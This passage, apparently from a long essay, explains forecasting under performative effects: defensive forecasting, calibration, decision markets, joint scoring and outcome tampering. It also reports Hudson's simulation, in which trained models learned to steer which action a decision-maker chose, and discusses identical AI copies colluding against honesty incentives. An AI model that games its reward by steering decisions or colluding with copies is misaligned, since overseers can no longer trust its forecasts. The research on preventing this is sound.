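After the first round the only error is negative, so S is negative everywhere and the newspaper prints 0% in the second. From the third round on, it prints the forecast at which the positive errors from lower forecasts and the negative errors from higher ones cancel. Vovk and colleagues observe that the forecasts against this opponent must converge to 50% if the sceptic uses tests of every width, however narrow.

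The rule gives sensible forecasts when outcomes don't react to them. On 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the past frequency. When Vovk and colleagues followed the tosses with 1,000 noes, its forecasts fell fairly quickly.

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give an elementary proof of how fast the errors shrink. Let E be the total error so far, and suppose the only test is whether E stays small. After the next round,

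new E² = E² + 2E(*y* − *p*) + (*y* − *p*)².

The defensive choice of *p* keeps the middle term from ever being positive, so E² grows by at most 1 a round, and after T rounds E is at most √T. The same argument works for the weighted errors at every forecast level at once. Suppose the newspaper has printed 10,000 forecasts, and 5,000 of them were very close to 70%. The total error near 70% is then at most about 100 events, so the frequency of events among those 5,000 forecasts is within about 2 percentage points of the forecast.

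How useful this is depends on the test. If the newspaper tests only its overall average, the method amounts to forecasting whatever happened last time. Perdomo and Recht show that after T forecasts, the average forecast is then within 1/T of the average outcome, which is almost as good as possible. In the road example, this newspaper alternates between 0% and 100% and is completely wrong every day.

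Perdomo and Recht defend the method as bookkeeping, in which each forecast corrects for past mistakes without any insight into the future. They are right that the guarantee needs no assumption about how outcomes arise, but it covers only the record as a whole. A driver who relies on tomorrow's forecast also has to assume that the future will resemble the past, and they stress that no theorem about the algorithm supports that assumption.

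### Smooth calibration

The newspaper can be calibrated against an authority that would otherwise make calibration impossible, because a continuous test can't sharply separate a forecast just below 50% from one just above it. Foster and Hart (2018) define calibration using such a test in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*. They call a forecast "leaky" if the people who determine the outcome learn it first.

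In one of their examples, a forecaster gives a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and a 29.99% chance on 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. By the usual score she is badly calibrated. But all her forecasts are close to 30%, and it rains on 30% of the 300 days. The smoothed score therefore replaces each day's forecast and outcome with weighted averages over all the days, giving more weight to days with similar forecasts. It then measures the gap between the two averages.

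Suppose the newspaper prints 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The authority closes the road on odd days only, so there is a jam on half the days. The usual score is about 50 points. Smoothing with weights that fall steadily from 1 for equal forecasts to 0 for forecasts one point apart reduces the score to about half a point.

The original road-closure example, where the chance of a jam is 80% unless the road is closed, has a similar solution. The newspaper can print 49.99% on five days out of eight and 50.01% on the other three. Jams follow 80% of the lower forecasts and none of the higher ones, so they occur on 50% of days overall.

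Foster and Hart proved that a forecaster can guarantee a smoothed score as close to zero as she likes against any opponent, even one who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Her procedure can be deterministic, use only a fixed number of past rounds, and choose from a finite list of forecasts. But a score near zero does not guarantee that the forecasts serve readers well. For example, a driver who rounds the forecast to 50% learns the right frequency of jams but misses that the last digit perfectly predicts the road closures.

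When *f* is continuous, no such trick is available, and smooth calibration requires most forecasts to be close to fixed points, the correct forecasts that Grunberg and Modigliani had shown to exist. Over many rounds with forecasts near *p*, the event happens with a frequency near *f*(*p*), so the forecaster is calibrated only if *f*(*p*) is close to *p*. This holds however steep *f* is, and she doesn't need to know *f*. In the bank example with a slope of 0.3, she will nearly always print about 70%. The score-maximising 85% would fail the test, because runs would follow it only 74.5% of the time.

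Perdomo applies these methods to performative prediction. He runs a defensive algorithm for *n* rounds on the outcomes it helps to cause, and keeps the *n* forecasting rules it used. For each new case, he draws one of the rules at random and publishes its forecast. The calibration error shrinks like 1/√*n*, about as fast as if the forecasts had no influence. The guarantee can also hold separately for groups such as large and small banks. His tests must be continuous in the forecast, but the response function can jump anywhere, as it does when school counsellors give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of success is below a cut-off.

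### Combining models defensively

The basic weighting rule turns out to be a case of defensive forecasting. Let the sceptic be a group of Kelly bettors, one for each model, who bet at the printed price *p*. A model with wealth *w* and forecast *q* then stakes

S(*p*) = *w*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

The models' stakes add up to zero when *p* is the wealth-weighted average of their forecasts. So a newspaper that protects itself from its own models prints this average, which is called the linear pool.

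Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, proved that defensive forecasting achieves the same regret bound as his aggregating algorithm. He also found that it can handle "second-guessing" models, whose forecasts depend continuously on the pooled forecast. The newspaper must then find a *p* equal to the weighted average of forecasts that themselves depend on *p*. The intermediate value theorem again guarantees that one exists.

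Second-guessing models are useful when the forecast influences the event, because they can represent theories of how people react. Suppose a pool starts with equal weights on 100 such models, each with its own response function *f*(*p*), and one of them is correct. The regret bound applies to that model too, so the pool's total log loss exceeds the correct model's by at most ln 100. By the same calculation as for rain, the printed forecast is expected to be 10 points or more from the true chance in at most about 230 rounds. The pool of models fixed at 90% and 10% missed the self-defeating event by 40 points on average, because neither model's forecast depended on the printed one.

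Calibration tests offer another way to combine models. Write *h* for a model's forecast and *p* for the newspaper's. For any outcome *y*,

(*p* − *y*)² − (*h* − *y*)² = 2(*p* − *h*)(*p* − *y*) − (*p* − *h*)².

If the newspaper tests whether its errors are correlated with *p* or with *h*, defensive forecasting keeps the total of the first term on the right below a multiple of √T. The newspaper's total squared error can then exceed the model's by at most that amount, and is much lower than the model's if their forecasts often disagree. The newspaper can use one set of tests to get this guarantee against many models.

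Perdomo uses tests of this kind to show that, under squared error, a calibrated forecaster is performatively stable relative to a comparison set of models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* derives a form of stability from low regret alone, without assuming anything about how people respond, even when past forecasts have lasting effects. How strict this kind of stability is depends on the comparison set. The pool of models at 90% and 10% meets it because neither model would have scored much better on the same outcomes.

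Later work has made defensive forecasting more powerful. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) combines many weak models, each of which may be only slightly better than guessing. The Brier score of the combined forecasts at least roughly matches that of the best predictor built by adding the weak models together. This holds for every series of outcomes, even one chosen in response to the forecasts. If the weak models are reliably informative, the forecasts also become accurate at a guaranteed rate. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends defensive forecasting beyond yes-or-no events. It produces whole distributions, and a large class of tests gives the same average result on outcomes simulated from those distributions as on the real outcomes.

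### Calibrated but unhelpful

When there are several fixed points, calibration doesn't determine which one the newspaper prints. In the bank-run example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, and a newspaper that prints the same one of these every week passes every calibration test. Re-fitting at least moves the forecast away from 60%, but a calibrated forecaster who prints 60% has no reason to change it.

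A calibrated forecast can also be as uninformative as possible. In the example behind Perdomo's result on squared error, the true chance is one point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. A newspaper that chooses at random between 50% and a figure just above it passes every continuous test, with an expected squared error of about 0.25. If it printed 0% instead, the chance would be 1%. That forecast would be off by one point, but readers could be almost certain of the outcome, and the expected squared error would be only 0.01.

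*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds a sharper limit for prediction sets, which are lists of possible outcomes that must include the real one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A list of every possible outcome always meets this requirement but is useless. L measures how strongly the population responds to the forecast. When L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both 90% coverage and a list that rules anything out. When L is below 1, useful lists are possible, but the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is about 2 when L is 0.3 and 100 when L is 0.9. The limit is compatible with Perdomo's theorem, because a calibrated forecast of 50% doesn't rule anything out.

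Calibration is also not good evidence of expertise, because a forecaster can guarantee it whatever happens. Foster and Hart (2023) point out that this casts doubt on what a calibration test measures. A newspaper could achieve a perfect calibration record by carefully tracking its own errors, without understanding banks.

In medicine, good calibration can be a warning sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) considers models that predict a patient's outcome and that doctors use to choose treatments. If a model was calibrated for every type of patient before the hospital adopted it and still is afterwards, each type of patient must face the same risk as before. The doctors have therefore either not changed their treatments or changed them only where it made no difference to that risk. If the model had helped them save lives, its old predictions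 of death would now be too high.

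## Forecasts that decide which action is taken

A doctor choosing between treatments can ask for a separate forecast for each one. These conditional forecasts can be correct even when no single forecast would be. In the road-closure example, the correct forecasts are 80% if the road stays open and 0% if it closes, whatever the newspaper prints.

Boeken and colleagues work out when conditioning removes the forecast's influence. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are robust and half are frail, and treatment A cures 80% of the robust and 40% of the frail. If a hopeful forecast leads the doctors to give A to everyone, it cures 60% of them. If a gloomier forecast leads the doctors to give A only to robust patients, it cures 80%. The chance of a cure given treatment A therefore still depends on the forecast. If the forecaster also conditions on robustness, the chance is 80% for robust patients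 and 40% for frail ones, whatever she publishes.

Their Theorem 1 generalizes this. If we know only which variables can affect which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditioning variables block every route by which the forecast could be informative about the outcome. The condition would also fail if patients recovered faster after reading an encouraging forecast, because the forecast would then affect recovery by a route other than the choice of treatment.

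Even when the condition holds, the forecasts still influence which treatment the doctors choose.

### Steering the choice

Suppose treatment A would cure 60% of patients and treatment B 10%. A clinic asks one forecaster for both probabilities, gives the treatment with the higher forecast, and pays her the quadratic score of that forecast. It can't score the other forecast, because nobody sees what the other treatment would have done.

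| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Treatment given | Expected score | Patients cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | A | 0.52 | 60% |
| 5% | 10% | B | 0.82 | 10% |

The forecaster scores better by giving a falsely low forecast for A, because the outcome of B is easier to predict. The clinic can't detect this from its records. Her forecast for B is exactly right, so she passes any calibration test, and her false forecast for A is never checked against an outcome.

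Robin Hanson's original 1999 proposal for decision markets has this flaw. It runs one prediction market for each action and cancels bets on the actions the decision-maker rejects. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how this rewards misreporting. They also proved that if there is a single forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric score can guarantee both an honest forecast and the best choice. A symmetric score is one that treats all outcomes alike.

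A trader may also steer the decision towards an action because she knows something about it that the market doesn't. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind 40%. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 33%. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she earns 0.22 on average for correcting the solar forecast. The market already scores her relative to the previous forecast, so relative scoring doesn't solve the problem by itself.

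Sometimes even the forecast for the chosen action is wrong. Suppose the clinic prefers B because it costs less, and gives B whenever the forecast for B is at least 15%. If the forecaster honestly reports 10%, the clinic gives A and her expected score is 0.52. If she reports 15%, the clinic gives B and her expected score is 0.815. Boeken and colleagues' impossibility theorem generalises this example. Under some scores, such as the quadratic and logarithmic scores, a slightly wrong forecast of a predictable outcome can beat a perfect forecast of an unpredictable one. No such score elicits correct forecasts under every way of choosing actions, even if the forecast affects only the choice of action and even if the decision-maker chooses at random.

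### Errors that no outcome corrects

Pooled forecasts can lead a clinic to choose B even when no one is trying to steer the choice. Suppose the clinic uses the basic weighting rule for two models that both predict B will cure 10% of patients. One correctly predicts that A will cure 60%, and the other predicts 5%. With equal starting weights, the pooled forecast for A is 32.5%, so the clinic begins with A.

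Each cure divides the odds in favour of the pessimistic model by 12, and each failure multiplies them by 2.375. If A fails on the first three patients, which has a 6.4% chance, the pessimistic model's weight reaches 93% and the pooled forecast for A falls to 8.8%. The clinic then switches to B, and because the models agree about B, their weights never change again. The pool gets stuck this way in about 7% of histories, counting those where the bad luck comes later.

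From then on, the pool's forecasts for B are correct and neither model scores better than the pool. The regret bound holds, and the average score is higher than it was while the clinic used A. But the clinic cures 10% of its patients when it could cure 60%. If the pessimistic model also forecast B slightly better, it would gain weight. Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist had a similar problem while she kept to one price, because she couldn't use her sales to correct her beliefs about the other.

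### Choosing at random

The clinic can get a stuck pool unstuck by occasionally giving the treatment with the lower forecast. If it does so for 5% of patients, another cure with A will take about 33 patients on average, and one cure is usually enough to make A's forecast the higher one again.

Random choice alone doesn't make a strategic forecaster honest, so Chen and colleagues also change her payment. They divide the score by the probability that the decision-maker would choose the action taken. If a clinic gives a treatment 5% of the time, the score for that treatment's forecast is multiplied by 20 when the treatment is given, so on average every forecast counts equally. They compare this to grading by a teaching assistant who has time for only one question on each exam. If the assistant might choose any question, and weights the grade by how unlikely that choice was, students have no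 reason to neglect any question.

In the clinic example, a forecaster who reports honestly now expects to score 0.52 for A and 0.82 for B, a total of 1.34. If she instead reports 5% for A, the clinic gives B to 95% of patients, but her expected score for A falls to −0.085 and her total to 0.735. She can still change which treatment the clinic favours, but doing so doesn't raise her expected total score.

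Chen and colleagues prove that a strictly proper decision market must give every action some chance of being taken. Suppose two traders disagree only about the effects of an action that the decision-maker will never take. Any given report has the same expected score for both, so the market can't reward each of them for reporting her own belief. The decision-maker can set the probabilities after reading the final forecasts, as long as the traders trust her to give every action some chance.

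Keeping the forecaster honest in this way lowers the cure rate. With a 5% chance of B, the clinic cures 57.5% of its patients instead of 60%. It could give B to only one patient in a thousand, but the score for B would then be multiplied by a thousand, and the forecaster's pay would depend heavily on luck. Hudson objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Training an AI system with very small probabilities also requires very large amounts of data.

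Another open question is how well these markets pool information. Chen and colleagues expect them to do as well as separate prediction markets if what traders know about one action is independent of what they know about the others, but they don't settle the general case. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) later adapts the design to trading in securities, and *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses it to train groups of artificial agents.

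Boeken and colleagues' penalty for inaccurate forecasts doesn't require the clinic to know the probabilities of its choices, but it needs at least two patients for every treatment that the clinic gives. If *n* patients receive a treatment with a forecast of *p*, and a fraction *r* of them recover, the penalty is

(*r* − *p*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

With two patients, this is the same penalty as for the two banks. It removes the reward for steering, because a correct forecast always has an expected penalty of zero. But it doesn't discourage steering either. A forecaster who reports 5% for A and 10% for B also expects no penalty, because the clinic gives only B.

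### Paying for good outcomes

The clinic could instead give the forecaster a stake in the patient's recovery. Suppose it pays her a bonus of 1 if the patient recovers and, whatever the outcome, subtracts the squared error of her forecast for the treatment given. If that treatment has a chance *q* of working, an honest forecast earns her *q*² on average. She expects 0.36 if the clinic gives A and only 0.01 if it gives B, so she wants it to give A. For a given treatment, the bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, so she also forecasts A honestly. This score avoids Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result because it isn't symmetric.

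Othman and Sandholm found scores of this kind for decisions with one good and one bad outcome. Chen and colleagues extended this to many outcomes by asking a single expert to recommend an action. They proved that a score can make the expert recommend the action the decision-maker likes best exactly when a suitable convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent the decision-maker's preferences. Anyone who maximises an expected payoff meets this condition.

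Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that these schemes amount to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the decision-maker's project. Suppose the clinic offers one share at each whole-cent price from 1 to 99 cents, and every share pays $1 if the patient recovers. If the clinic will give A, the forecaster buys the 59 shares that cost less than 60 cents. She pays $17.70 and expects to receive $35.40. If it will give B, she buys nine shares for 45 cents and expects to receive 90 cents. She expects to profit more from A, so she recommends it, and her purchases show how likely she thinks it is to work.

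With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the decision-maker can strictly reward honesty only about the expected payoff of the recommended action. She can't also reward an accurate forecast of a particular side effect, for example, without distorting the recommendation. Suppose the best treatment has four equally likely outcomes, while another is certain to kill the patient. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecaster expects 0.25 for recommending the best treatment and 1 for recommending the fatal one.

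Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the expected payoffs of any two actions differ by more than a known amount. The decision-maker pays the forecaster the payoff that results, plus a proper score too small to outweigh that difference. The forecaster then recommends the best action and forecasts all its outcomes honestly. If two actions might be almost equally good, the proper score must be very small.

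All these schemes require the decision-maker to put a value on each outcome. Hudson considers this a serious obstacle for AI systems, because people find it hard to specify what they value, and an outcome might change their values or prevent them from reporting honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, none should be able to sell shares short, since a short seller gains when the project fails. An expert may also have private reasons to prefer one decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating her for what she loses when the decision-maker chooses something else, but its model assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast.

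Scoring advice is much easier when the decision doesn't affect the event. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) scores a recommendation by how valuable it would have been given an independently observed outcome, whether or not anyone followed it. This works for advice about carrying an umbrella, because everyone can see whether it rained, but not for advice about treatments, because the clinic can't see what the rejected treatment would have done. For treatments, *Beyond Self-Resolution* lists the existing remedies, including random choice and Hudson's joint scoring, as interchangeable modules, although only some of them require the clinic to give bad treatments or put a value on outcomes.

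### Competition between forecasters

Hudson's method requires neither of these, but it does need at least two forecasters. The decision-maker rewards each forecaster with her own score for the chosen action minus the average of the others' scores. In the basic version, the clinic is "optimistic", meaning it gives the treatment with the highest single forecast.

With two forecasters and the quadratic score, the expected payment is twice the difference between the rival's squared error and one's own:

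| Her forecasts for A and B | Rival's forecasts for A and B | Treatment given | Her expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10% | 60%, 10% | A | 0 |
| 5%, 10% | 60%, 10% | A | −0.605 |
| 60%, 90% | 60%, 10% | B | −1.28 |
| 5%, 10% | 5%, 10% | B | 0 |
| 60%, 10% | 5%, 10% | A | 0.605 |

A forecaster can't stop the clinic from giving A by understating A, because the clinic can still act on her rival's forecast. She can make the clinic give B by overstating B, but she then loses to a more accurate rival. If both forecasters understate A, the clinic gives B and neither loses anything, but either could earn 0.605 by telling the truth. As in the two-trader market with equal weights, neither gains by making the outcome more predictable.

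Hudson's main theorem is that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and every forecaster reports honestly about it. Forecasts for other actions may still be wrong. For example, both forecasters could say that B cures 2% of patients and lose nothing by it. Hudson shows that the clinic could make all forecasts honest by always giving a treatment on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. But then even a tiny honest disagreement would determine the treatment, regardless of how well it works.

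A safer option is to choose at random among several good actions. Under suitable conditions, Hudson's forecasters are strictly better off being honest about every action that has some chance of being chosen. Unlike Chen and colleagues' scheme, this approach never requires the clinic to include a treatment in the random choice that it would refuse to use if it knew the truth.

The clinic may also be reluctant to ignore the lower forecasts. With two forecasters, it can safely average their forecasts if it maximises an expected payoff, but a larger group can get stuck on false forecasts that no member can correct alone. Suppose 20 forecasters all say that A never works and B cures 10%. If one of them instead reported 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages would move only to 5% and 9.5%, so the clinic would still give B. Each forecaster has too little weight to expose a shared lie, although small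 weights kept traders honest when their reports moved a published price. Hudson shows that the problem disappears if groups of forecasters can change their reports together. The clinic can also pick one forecaster at random and follow her forecasts. In equilibrium, all the forecasters agree on the best treatment, so it doesn't matter whom the clinic picks.

Hudson also proves that any symmetric scheme with this guarantee must use a zero-sum score, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem doesn't rule out selling shares, which isn't symmetric because it treats good and bad outcomes differently.

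Vague descriptions of the actions can bring back the influence that conditioning removed. In Hudson's example, a professor is choosing a restaurant for lunch. If the forecasts don't specify the meal, a prediction that she won't enjoy a restaurant could make her order something cheap there. More detailed descriptions solve this but may make the list of actions very long. Hudson's search splits the list in half, gets a forecast of what will happen if the final choice comes from each half, keeps the better half, and repeats. Searching 1,024 actions takes ten comparisons. A faster version first uses a separate forecaster to predict which action the decision-maker will eventually choose, then compares that action with all the others together. In equilibrium, one comparison is enough.

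### A test with simulated decisions

Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities. The decision-maker had random preferences and was more likely to take actions whose forecasts it preferred. Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes under the logarithmic score, and deliberately let them learn from how their predictions affected the choice of action.

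Models trained only on their own scores learned to influence which action was chosen. They became the most accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply. The decision-maker's payoff stopped rising earlier, and at a lower level, than with joint scoring.

Hudson tried two kinds of joint scoring. One compared each prediction with an identical copy that the training treated as fixed. The other compared two different predictions from the same model, produced by randomly switching off parts of its network. With both, accuracy across all actions kept improving, and so did the decision-maker's payoff.

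A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Training with two different predictions reduced the steering faster and further than preventing the models from learning through their effect on the choice. Training against an identical copy had about the same effect as preventing that learning, because identical predictions have a relative score of zero whichever action the decision-maker takes. A model therefore gains nothing by changing the choice and can only learn to be more accurate.

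Hudson found no major changes with the Brier score, with averaged forecasts or with more than two predictions. But the decision-maker in the main experiments chose every action with some probability, so outcomes could eventually correct errors about any of them. This is an easier case than the one in Hudson's main theorem, where the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Restricting the choice to actions of above-median value didn't change the results much, though the decision-maker could still choose among several actions.

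### Collusion and unequal information

Forecasters who collude can't increase their total payment, because it is always zero, but they may gain in other ways. Suppose both own shares in the company that makes B, and agree to say that A cures only 5% of patients. Either could earn 0.605 by breaking the agreement, so it will probably collapse unless each gains more than that from the company's success. It could also survive if they expect to work together again and can punish each other later. Hudson's theorem doesn't address repeated interactions like this, because it covers a single decision.

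Copies of the same AI system raise another difficulty. The equilibrium argument assumes that one forecaster can change her report while her rival's stays the same. Two identical programs that receive the same question will give the same answer, so each always earns zero, whether or not the answer is honest. Hudson's training avoids this by treating the rival's prediction as fixed during each update. If a system instead chose its report knowing that its copy would give the same one, the score would give it no incentive to be honest.

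Unequal information is a more basic problem, because the theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose A still cures 60% of patients but B now cures 50%, and the rival honestly believes that B cures only 10%. If she is honest too, the clinic gives A and neither earns anything. If she reports 61% for B, the clinic gives B. She is wrong by 11 points and her rival by 40, so she expects to earn

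2 × (0.40² − 0.11²) = 0.30.

She steers the clinic to the worse treatment because she has a bigger advantage over her rival there. If he foresaw this, he might raise his forecast for B above his own estimate, since the clinic will give B mainly when she has good news about it.

Hudson leaves this case to future work and cites the experiments with two different predictions as evidence that disagreement doesn't lead to dishonesty. That evidence is limited because random differences between two versions of one model don't give either a lasting advantage on a particular action.

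A clinic that expects some forecasters to know more than others can separate the recommendation from the forecast. It gives one forecaster a share in the clinic's success and asks her which treatment to use. It then asks a second forecaster, who has no say in the choice, how likely that treatment is to work, and pays him by a proper score. Both have reason to be honest whatever the other knows. But the clinic must again put a value on the outcomes, and the recommendation draws on only one forecaster's knowledge.

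## Forecasters who bring about what they predict

The clinic's second forecaster has no say in which treatment the patient gets, but he may still affect whether it works. If he is a nurse on the ward, he can predict that the patient will recover and then take unusually good care of her, or predict that she won't and neglect her. Either would be outcome tampering, like the large depositor's withdrawal after betting on a bank run.

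A competitor who bets on a bank run that he doesn't expect, to make the bank look weak, is pushing the price. An employee who bets on a run because he has seen the accounts is trading on inside information. The difference between the depositor and the employee can be small because, as Chakraborty and Das observe in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, a trader's information sometimes comes from power over the event. For example, a software engineer may know that a product will be late because she can delay it.

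Macey and Enriques (2026) argue that a prediction market benefits society mainly through the information in its prices. By that standard, the employee's bets are useful and the competitor's are harmful. The depositor's bets are harder to judge, because she makes the price accurate by causing the run.

### What tampering is worth

Suppose a forecaster receives a proper score, and her forecast itself doesn't affect the event. If the true chance is *q*, an honest report earns her G(*q*) on average, where G is the convex curve behind the score. If she first moves the chance to *q*′ and then reports that honestly, she earns G(*q*′). Tampering therefore gains her

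G(*q*′) − G(*q*),

and it pays whenever it costs her less than this, counting the risk of punishment.

Because G is convex, each further step towards certainty raises her expected score by more than the last. Under the quadratic score, raising the chance from 50% to 60% gains 0.02, while raising it from 90% to 100% gains 0.18. If every ten points cost her 0.08, the first step alone would lose money, but going from 50% to 100% would gain 0.50 at a cost of 0.40. With costs like these, she either leaves the event alone or makes it certain.

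She can gain without changing how often the event happens. Suppose its chance is 50%, and she privately tosses a coin, causing the event on heads and preventing it on tails. The event still happens half the time, but her expected score rises from 0.5 to 1. An investigator checking for an unusual number of bank runs would therefore not detect her interference.

Prediction markets pay a trader for how much her report's score improves on the score of the current market price. If the price is *m* and she secretly changes the event's probability to *q*′ before reporting it, her expected payment under the quadratic score is 2(*q*′ − *m*)². At a price of 70%, she earns 0.18 by making the event certain and 0.98 by making it impossible. A trader who can bring about either outcome equally easily will therefore choose the one with the lower market probability, because its shares are cheaper.

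A forecaster who receives a relative score also needs to keep what she is doing secret. If the other traders find out, the price moves to *q*′ before she trades and she earns nothing. But a forecaster who receives her own score earns G(*q*′) even if everyone knows.

### A trader who fixes every outcome

Suppose a trader starts with 1% of the money in a betting market. The rest belongs to traders who always forecast 50%, which is correct as long as nobody interferes. In each round she secretly tosses a coin, makes the outcome match the toss, and gives that outcome a probability of 100%. If everyone bets by the Kelly rule, each trader's wealth changes in proportion to the probability they gave the actual outcome, so the ratio of her wealth to her rivals' doubles every round.

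| Rounds completed | Her share of the wealth | Market's probability for the next outcome she fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 53.7% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 62.2% |
| 7 | 56.4% | 78.2% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 95.6% |

A market shifts wealth to a forecaster who controls an event much faster than to one who understands it. Starting from equal wealth, a forecaster who controls the event would reach a 99-to-1 wealth advantage over her rival in seven rounds. An honest forecaster who knew that the chance was 70% needed about 213 rounds, on average, to do the same against a rival who said 60%.

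The market passes all the usual tests for having converged on an accurate model. By the regret bound, its total log loss cannot exceed 4.6, because she has no loss. Its forecasts become calibrated and approach the true probabilities given what she has already decided. The argument for convergence when forecasts can't affect events requires only that some model give the true probability, and hers does. The market's forecasts are useful to a depositor deciding whether to withdraw his money today.

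But her forecasts reflect no knowledge of banks. They would be no better than anyone else's for a bank she couldn't influence, and they would stop being accurate if she lost her influence and kept forecasting with certainty. The traders who lost their money were right about what would have happened without her. It seems best to say that the market has converged on accurate forecasts but not on an accurate model of banks. No scoring rule can reveal this difference from her record alone, because a score depends only on forecasts and outcomes. The organiser would need to test her on events she can't influence.

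Her profits eventually shrink, because they come from her rivals. If the market holds $10,000 in total, she makes $98 in the first round and about $1,700 in the seventh, but only $59 in the fourteenth. Once fixing an outcome costs more than it earns, she will stop. She then has no secret information, so she forecasts 50% like everyone else, and the market's forecasts for the banks are accurate again. A forecaster who is paid her own score by the organiser doesn't have this reason to stop.

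### Tamperers on opposite sides

Now suppose one trader works to cause runs and another works equally hard to prevent them, so the chance of a run stays at 50%. If each forecasts a 90% chance of the outcome she wants, both are overconfident. A bystander who forecasts 50% gains an average of 0.51 in log wealth per round relative to each of them, and ends up with nearly all the money.

The result changes if the richer trader has more influence on the outcome. Suppose there is no bystander, and the chance of a run equals the wealth-weighted average of the two traders' forecasts. The event is then fully self-fulfilling, and one trader ends up with all the wealth through luck.

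If both traders knew how their opposing efforts to influence the outcome would turn out, both would forecast 50%, and neither would hold a bet that made those efforts worthwhile. The contest lasts only if they disagree. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models such disagreement among employees who bet on whether a project will finish on time. The employees start with different beliefs, receive private information and dislike risk. Each can raise or lower the log odds of success, at a cost that rises ever more steeply with the size of the change. In equilibrium, the price reveals the combined effect of the employees' information and their efforts to change the outcome.

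Employees who bet on success help the project, and those who bet on failure sabotage it. When two employees are equally averse to risk, each tampers until the marginal cost equals the difference between her belief and the price, divided by her risk aversion. Suppose that once all the information is in and the tampering is done, one believes the chance of success is 40% and the other 20%. The price is then 29%, so the optimist is 11 points from the price and the pessimist 9. If the cost of tampering is proportional to the square of the change it produces, the optimist works a little harder, and about 90% of their combined effort cancels out.

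The net tampering raises the chance of success when the price is below 50% and lowers it when the price is above 50%. This happens because a given change in log odds has the largest effect on a probability near 50%, so the employee whose belief is closer to 50% has more to gain. The net tampering moves the price towards 50% but never past it. A single tamperer with a proper score would do the opposite, since she wants the outcome to be nearly certain.

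Ottaviani and Sørensen assume in their model that employees take the market price as given, which they call perhaps unrealistic. The price is a proper posterior probability only because of the particular form of risk aversion they assume, and without that assumption they expect tampering to bias the price. They leave open how much tampering occurs in real companies.

### Traders who vote on the outcome

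Opposed bets are less likely when the traders can profit by cooperating. Chakraborty and Das show this with two risk-neutral traders, Alice and Bob, whose votes determine the outcome. Each receives a private signal, 0 or 1, about the thing they are voting on. Alice trades first, then Bob, unless he misses the market, which happens with a known probability. They then vote 0 or 1, and the market pays according to the average of the two votes. If Bob missed the market, he votes honestly. Otherwise, both vote for whatever earns them the most, since there is no penalty for a false vote.

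This resembles an experimental market in which students bet on the share of positive ratings that students would give their instructors. It also resembles Augur, a platform where the people who report an event's outcome can bet on it.

Suppose the market opens at 50% and pays each trader the amount by which she reduces the squared error. If Alice raises the price, she will vote 1, because a higher outcome now pays her more. Bob infers this from her trade. He knows the outcome will be 1 if he votes 1 and one half if he votes 0. Since he can move the price to the correct value either way, he prefers whichever outcome is further from the price Alice left. The two are equally far from 75%, so Bob is willing to vote with Alice if she stops there, but he does better to vote against her if she goes any higher.

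In the collusive equilibrium, Alice therefore moves the price to 75%, Bob moves it to 100%, and both vote 1. (If Alice thinks Bob's signal is more likely to be 0, they do the reverse.) The organiser pays Alice 0.1875 and Bob 0.0625. The final price matches the outcome exactly, as in the market where one trader fixed every outcome, but it reflects almost nothing of what either trader privately knew. Under the logarithmic score, Alice moves the price to 80%, and her share of the profit falls from 75% to about 68%.

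When Bob is sufficiently unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict his honest vote, and her price equals her true expectation of the outcome. If their signals are related, an observer can also work out her signal from the price. Chakraborty and Das present this as a reason for optimism about markets where some of the people who decide the outcome don't trade. In one of their examples, though, with the quadratic score and a 75% chance that Bob's signal is 1, collusion persists unless the chance that Bob stays away exceeds about 95%.

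The result is less bleak when other people also vote, provided they vote honestly and don't trade. There are still two kinds of equilibria, but even when Bob trades, he no longer knows the exact outcome. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) studies two traders who can each act to influence the event over several rounds, and includes the costs of their actions.

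### Rewards that do not encourage harm

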